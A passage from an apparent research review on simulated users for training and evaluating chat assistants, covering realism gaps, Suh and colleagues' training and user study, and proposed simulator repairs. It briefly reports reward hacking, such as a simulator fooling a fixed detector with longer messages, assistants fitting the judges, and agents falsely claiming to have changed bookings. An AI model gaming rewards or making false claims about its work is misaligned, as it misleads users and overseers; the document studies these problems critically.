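Simulated customers also gave more generous ratings than human participants when both answered the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%. It also expressed more willingness to use the agent again, although it was slightly stricter in judging whether the task had succeeded. The inflation varied too much between questions to cancel out like a constant offset, so a reward based on these ratings would depend heavily on which questions it included.

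Scores from a fixed rule, used in place of a judge, also disagreed with people's reports. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the final database matches the expected one. People reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule measures little of what users experience. But users may be mistaken in some of these cases. A customer who can't see the database may believe an agent that wrongly claims to have changed a booking, much as the shoppers in the RLHS study believed a false claim about 8K. Earlier audits also found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

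The human data in the comparison also have limits. The participants lived in the United States, mostly spoke English as their first language, and played customers with assigned problems. GPT-5 screened their conversations, and the researchers kept only those it rated as acceptable role-play, which may have removed some of the messier behaviour. The gaps could differ for document writing and emotional support.

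### Cooperation, disclosure and patience in other studies

Conversations in which people pursued their own goals show similar differences. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulated users attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real chats in 16 areas, including health, job applications and creative writing. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, wrote 418. Simulated users also revealed more about their lives, expressed more joy and gave much more positive feedback.

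The researchers labelled the messages and compared the real and simulated distributions using total variation, the same distance as in the bound.

| Simulated user | Type of request | Feedback | Emotion | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| UserLM | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.45, the value for GPT-4o-mini's feedback, a two-turn rollout could be off by 70% of the range of scores. With UserLM's value of 0.07, it could be off by about 13%. These percentages only indicate a rough scale, because 0.45 and 0.07 come from labels pooled across whole sets of conversations, whereas $\varepsilon$ compares the next message at a given point in a single conversation. CollabLLM also gives GPT-4o-mini a much more detailed prompt than this experiment did.

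Giving the simulated users a relevant background, such as a recent diabetes diagnosis, made them disclose even more, and the distance between GPT-5.2's simulated users and real users on personal information rose from 0.58 to 0.92. Some differences would directly affect a writing assistant's reward. For example, real people applying for jobs mostly wanted the assistant to write or edit something, while users simulated by GPT-4o-mini more often asked for advice on how to do it.

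UserLM came closest to people in Liu and colleagues' test but did badly in the customer-service study. It was trained on real chats from WildChat, which also supplied some of the conversations in Liu and colleagues' test, whereas τ-bench requires the user to follow a detailed script. A simulator's realism on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its realism on another. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found the same tension between sounding natural and staying on task among recent models. Prompted assistants repeated information too often. UserLM-8B repeated itself less but had communicated only 68% of its goals by the end of the conversation, compared with 90% for the newer UserLM-2.0.

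Patience is harder to measure than either of these, and overestimating it is the error most likely to make a clarifying question look too valuable. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM, notes that assistants playing users rarely end a conversation. But the two larger comparisons can't show how many real users would have left early. Liu and colleagues chose only chats in which the user had taken at least four turns, and didn't let the simulated users stop before then. Zhou and colleagues recruited people to complete a task. Yet about 30% of the conversations in the WildChat subset discussed earlier ended after one reply, for unknown reasons.

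Simulation error also varies with the task and the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, chosen so that its success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With people in the United States it averaged 45.2%, but the errors were larger on some groups of tasks and went in opposite directions. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this is a selection effect, since the agent can fail a task five times by bad luck and would probably do better in new simulated runs too.

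The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%) than with the first (50.6%). Changing only the model that played the user could shift the agent's measured success by almost 9 points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5 on the full set of retail tasks. This difference is larger than many of the improvements researchers report from training on downstream rewards.

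Low variety in simulated users is a separate problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes role-playing models as nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Averaging more rollouts with such a model doesn't add the missing reactions, so an assistant may never practise recovering from a confused or irritated reply.

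## Whether the gains reach real users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much simulation error matters. They trained the same assistant with different simulated users and asked people which version they preferred. People liked an assistant trained against a role-playing language model no better than the untrained one. They modestly preferred an assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages.

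### The same assistant with four simulated users

Every assistant in the main experiment started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and every simulated user ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Suh and colleagues compared four simulated users:

- *Role-play* follows the prompt from the CollabLLM paper, with a short summary of the user's goal in place of a finished article.
- *Role-play with a real opening* begins with a message that someone actually sent to ChatGPT, taken from WildChat.
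- *Role-play with personas* also has a real opening, and its instructions may tell it to be impatient, type carelessly or ask side questions.
- *Fine-tuned* has a real opening too, but it learned to write the later messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

The researchers trained the assistants with GRPO, comparing five conversations from each opening. Conversations lasted up to five turns. Two language-model judges, who knew the user's goal, rated how helpful the assistant was.

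The judges, the rubric and the starting model stayed the same, so any difference between the trained assistants comes from the simulated user or from chance. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, so their error margins don't cover variation between training runs. However, the four simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

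The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three judges not used in training checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
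| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning helped most, but using a real opening message accounted for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained without them.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in maths and coding, where Suh and colleagues suggest that success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

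### What 283 people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered a few planning questions. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked one reply and explained their choice. The conversation then continued from that reply.

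| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

These intervals account for each person making several choices. They rule out a strong preference for the role-play-trained assistant over the untrained one, but not a preference of a few points.

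Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but some found it too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts and clean structure of the assistant trained with role-play, but often found it stiff and said it used too many bullet points.

The study included only plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator, so its results can't separate the effect of a real opening from the effect of realistic later messages, both of which mattered on WildBench.

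The study also measured immediate preferences, and nobody rated a finished document. Both assistants answered the same mixed transcript at every turn. If an assistant asked a question that would have improved the draft three turns later, it got credit only if the participant preferred the question to the other assistant's reply. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage tended to grow in later turns, but the samples for each turn were small.

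### Performance with unfamiliar simulators

Each assistant also talked to the simulated users it had not trained with. A fifth simulator, kept for testing, was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

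| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

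Training against the plain role-play simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with that same simulator, but by only 12 in tests with either fine-tuned one. Training against the fine-tuned simulator raised the score by 20 to 24 points in every row. An experiment that trains and tests with the same role-playing model, as CollabLLM's automatic tests did with GPT-4o-mini, would not show this difference.

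Suh and colleagues then compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained on role-play with a real opening across conversations of different lengths. With the role-playing user, the gap between their scores stayed roughly constant. With the fine-tuned user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the role-play-trained one's score fell faster. The researchers attribute this to follow-up messages unlike any in its training, which move the conversation increasingly far from what it was trained on.

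That explanation fits the previous section's error bound, which grows with every simulated turn. But each point in the comparison averages conversations of a given length, and conversations may run longer because the task is hard or the assistant is doing badly, so some of the widening gap may come from these differences between long and short conversations.

### Larger simulators

A more capable model did not make a noticeably better role-player. Suh and colleagues repeated the persona version with two newer models. The resulting assistants met 57.5% of WildBench requirements with Qwen3-14B and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 57.7% for the original, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

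Using a larger fine-tuned simulator did improve the assistants trained with it. They met 60.7% of requirements with a simulator of 7 billion parameters, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion, so most of the gain came from the last increase in size.

### Training on real conversations without a simulator

A developer can also avoid simulation. Suh and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user message and trained the assistant on the judges' score for its next reply. This reward is immediate.

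The resulting assistant met 61.0% of WildBench requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% met by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and won 49.3% of direct comparisons between the two. It beat all three role-play-trained assistants, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons.

WildBench gives this method an advantage because its task, writing a single reply to a fixed transcript, is the same as in training. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, depending on the simulated user, but no people compared the two assistants.

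This is the study's closest comparison of looking ahead with not looking ahead, and it suggests that looking ahead helps slightly when the simulator is good. It also shows that a developer with only a role-playing model may do better with an immediate reward on real transcripts.

### What carries over to CollabLLM

The simulated user's prompt and the judges' rubric both came from the CollabLLM paper, so the result is a warning about that kind of simulator. It doesn't test CollabLLM's reward, because Suh and colleagues gave each conversation one score and applied it to every reply, whereas the multiturn-aware reward simulates several futures for each reply. They also left out CollabLLM's bonus for interactivity, its penalty for length and its comparison with a reference document.

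The difference in method could help or hurt CollabLLM. Its rollouts cover only two further turns, so the simulated user has less time to drift from real behaviour. But it has to rank replies to the same transcript, and the true values of those replies may differ by less than the simulator's error.

The user study covered only writing. The fine-tuned simulator made no significant difference to maths and coding on WildBench, so CollabLLM's results on those tasks may depend less on how realistic the simulated user is.

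### Why CollabLLM's own user study was positive

CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing user, yet the 201 people in its study rated it higher than the original model. Both studies used the same three kinds of writing and asked planning questions beforehand, so neither the kind of writing nor the planning can explain why their results differed.

What the participants judged probably matters more. In the CollabLLM study, each person worked with one assistant throughout and rated the finished document and the whole conversation, so a question could raise the ratings by leading to a better draft. In side-by-side comparison, raters judged the question against a reply that might already contain a draft.

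The rewards also differed. CollabLLM's directly favoured asking questions, and its participants were told to make a genuine effort to answer them. CollabLLM also had a version trained on document writing, which was closer to the test than the general chat Suh and colleagues trained on.

Chance is another possibility, since CollabLLM's lead in document ratings was only about twice its standard error. The two studies also used different assistants and different models to play the user.

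Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes learn useful behaviour from training with simulated users. DiscoverLLM and RLHS both trained models this way, and the models did better than their baselines with real people. However, the RLHS participants chose from prepared questions, so they had little opportunity to behave in ways the simulated customers had not.

I think the reward and the method of measurement matter most, but only a new experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train assistants with CollabLLM's reward and each kind of simulator, then have different people use each assistant from start to finish.

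### Proposed repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to make simulated training more reliable. People have compared the resulting assistants for only one of them.

| Repair | Test with people |
|---|---|
| Train the simulator on real users' messages | Yes, people compared the trained assistants |
| Also reward it for staying on task | None |
| Train it to pass as human | People judged its messages, not an assistant trained with it |
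| Have it rate the assistant | Researchers compared its ratings with people's |
| Train it on users' thoughts and difficult behaviour | Researchers compared an agent's success with real and simulated users |
| Start short rollouts from real conversations | None |
| Test with simulators not used in training | The user study above allows a partial check |

### Simulators trained on real user messages

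UserLM, the 2025 simulator from the previous section, learns to write the user's next message rather than the assistant's reply. It works from the conversation so far and a summary of the user's goal, and it also learns when to end the conversation. Suh and colleagues built their fine-tuned simulator the same way.

Their simulator differed most from the role-playing models in how it ended conversations. When the researchers replayed real conversations, the role-playing models almost never ended one, while the fine-tuned simulator usually detected when the person had left. This matters for clarifying questions, which look too valuable when every simulated user stays to answer them.

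The weakness of these simulators, as the previous section described, is that they wander off task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes UserLM-2.0, which continues from a fine-tuned simulator with reinforcement learning. Its reward for a conversation is

$$R = Q\,(C + N + T)$$

where $Q$ is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or switches roles, and 1 otherwise. $C$ is the share of the user's goals that the simulator communicates, and $N$ is 1 if a detector takes its messages for real ones and 0 if not. $T$ rewards leaving at the right time and penalises leaving early.

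When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations, without becoming more natural. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output.

A conversation counted as *valid* if it passed the checks in $Q$, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the user's goals and fooled at least one of three detectors. One detector was trained to recognise that particular simulator.

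| Simulated user | Specialist detector's average probability of "real" | Fools at least one detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.3% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 12.7% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 10.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 25.3% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.4% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

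UserLM-2.0 more than tripled the rate of the best earlier simulator, and its relative lead was even larger on complicated tasks, although all the simulators did poorly on those. As the number of goals in a task rose from one to seven, the share of valid conversations fell from 91% to 13% for UserLM-2.0 and from 56% to about 1% for Suh and colleagues' simulator. Reinforcement learning also made the simulator easier for the specialist to detect, so the rise in the share that gets past at least one detector overstates the improvement in naturalness.

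We don't know whether these gains would produce a better assistant. The simulator that helped in the user study produced valid conversations only 14.1% of the time on this test, so a simulator with obvious faults can still be useful for training.

### Simulators trained to pass as human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write messages that a judge could not tell from a particular person's. The judge sees the person's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be genuine, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

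$$\frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Scores above 5 earn no extra reward. Without this cap, the simulator could increase its reward by exaggerating whatever the judge scores as human-like, a problem the researchers had seen in early experiments.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. In chats with AI assistants, participants mistook the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only imitated real messages. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would be mistaken for real 50% of the time, so the simulator may still have exaggerated slightly in the assistant chats despite the cap.

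A simulated user can write convincing messages but make unrealistic decisions, and many downstream rewards depend on those decisions. In customer-service dialogues where about 51% of real customers left their contact details, general-purpose models playing the customer did so between 6% and 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore trained TRACER, a customer simulator, to match both the customer's final level of interest and how that interest changed during the conversation. This improved its F1 score for predicting which customers would leave their details by 11.4 points over the best alternative. In a separate test, people could barely tell its conversations from real ones.

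### Simulated users that rate the assistant

In most of these methods, one model plays the user and another judges the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both. Before writing each message, the simulated user produces a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed instructions. The rating serves as the reward.

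WildChat doesn't record what users were thinking, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer the assessments used for training from the conversations. They then compared the simulator's ratings with those people had given in 909 tutoring and writing conversations. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same size that were only prompted to act as users.

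They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several combinations of simulator and reward, and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulated user | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned, without assessments | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
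| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Simulated user | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The main benefit is cost. Replacing the judge with the simulated user's own ratings cut computation by more than half, without lowering the score.

The case for learning from real users also looks weaker in the table. With the same judge, the ordinary fine-tuned simulator beat the prompted one by only 0.8 points, about as much as results varied between test runs. The gap was 5.1 points in Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, which also used a real opening and a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and scored each turn separately, which may explain the difference.

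Using the simulated user's satisfaction as the reward also brings back the problem that RLHS addresses. Its hidden thoughts may cover only what a user could observe, such as formatting or whether the assistant followed every instruction. A customer who can't check a claim about 8K resolution would have no reason to lower the rating.

### Learned simulators as training environments

*MIMESIS* aims to make training difficult in the ways that real users are difficult. The researchers trained a simulator on conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They then trained it to show 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as hiding what it is looking for, gradually changing its requirements or refusing to clarify them. Finally, they froze the simulator and used it to train an agent.

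A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded at customer-service tasks 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4–84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. With two small open models as the customer, it succeeded only about 48% of the time. With simulators trained to play the customer, its success rate was always within 10.3 points of its rate with real people.

That human figure is the same one Zhou and colleagues reported for a GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused their conversations, some of the gap for commercial models would come from the stronger agent, not from easier customers.

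Across eight environments, agents trained with the MIMESIS simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. This held for all nine simulated users that had played no part in training. Adding a coaching model that turned the simulated user's private thoughts into advice during training improved the results a little more. After training, the agent sees only the conversation, as it would with a real user.

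Freezing the simulator keeps the training environment stable, but the agent keeps changing. It may start conversations unlike any the simulator learned from, where the simulator's behaviour is less reliable and easier to exploit.

### Short rollouts from real conversations

Suh and colleagues propose limiting that drift by starting each rollout partway through a real conversation. If a person exchanged four messages with a chatbot, a developer could keep the first three, generate several replies to the third, and simulate one or two turns after each. The rollout would rely on the simulator for only a small part of the conversation.

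The previous section's tighter bound, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, limits the error in a reply's value to at most 36% of the score's range after two simulated messages and 67% after five.

Starting simulations from real transcripts would fit CollabLLM well, since its reward already uses short rollouts. But the simulations would still miss benefits that appear after the rollout ends. The earlier replies in a real transcript also come from another model, often GPT-3.5 in WildChat, so the assistant would train on conversations that its own replies might never have led to.

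So far, the researchers have tried only the simplest form, in which the opening message is real and everything after it is simulated. They also suggest collecting new human conversations as the assistant improves and retraining the simulator on them. This would address drift more directly but bring back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Testing with simulators not used in training

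Cross-simulator tests are much cheaper than user studies, and they can show when an assistant has adapted too closely to one simulated user. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the tests identified the assistant that people liked best.

They were less reliable as a measure of improvement. The assistant trained with plain role-play scored 12 points above the untrained one when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, yet people had no clear preference between the two. The writing tasks in the user study may explain part of this. The judges in the simulated test had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may also have learned to produce what those judges score highly.

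Changing only the simulated user therefore leaves other errors in place. A stricter test would also use new judges, and simulators built on different models and trained on different conversations. All five of Suh and colleagues' simulated users ran on the same base model, and both fine-tuned ones were trained on WildChat. A lower score with an unfamiliar simulator is a useful warning, but a good score across many simulators can't replace a test with people.
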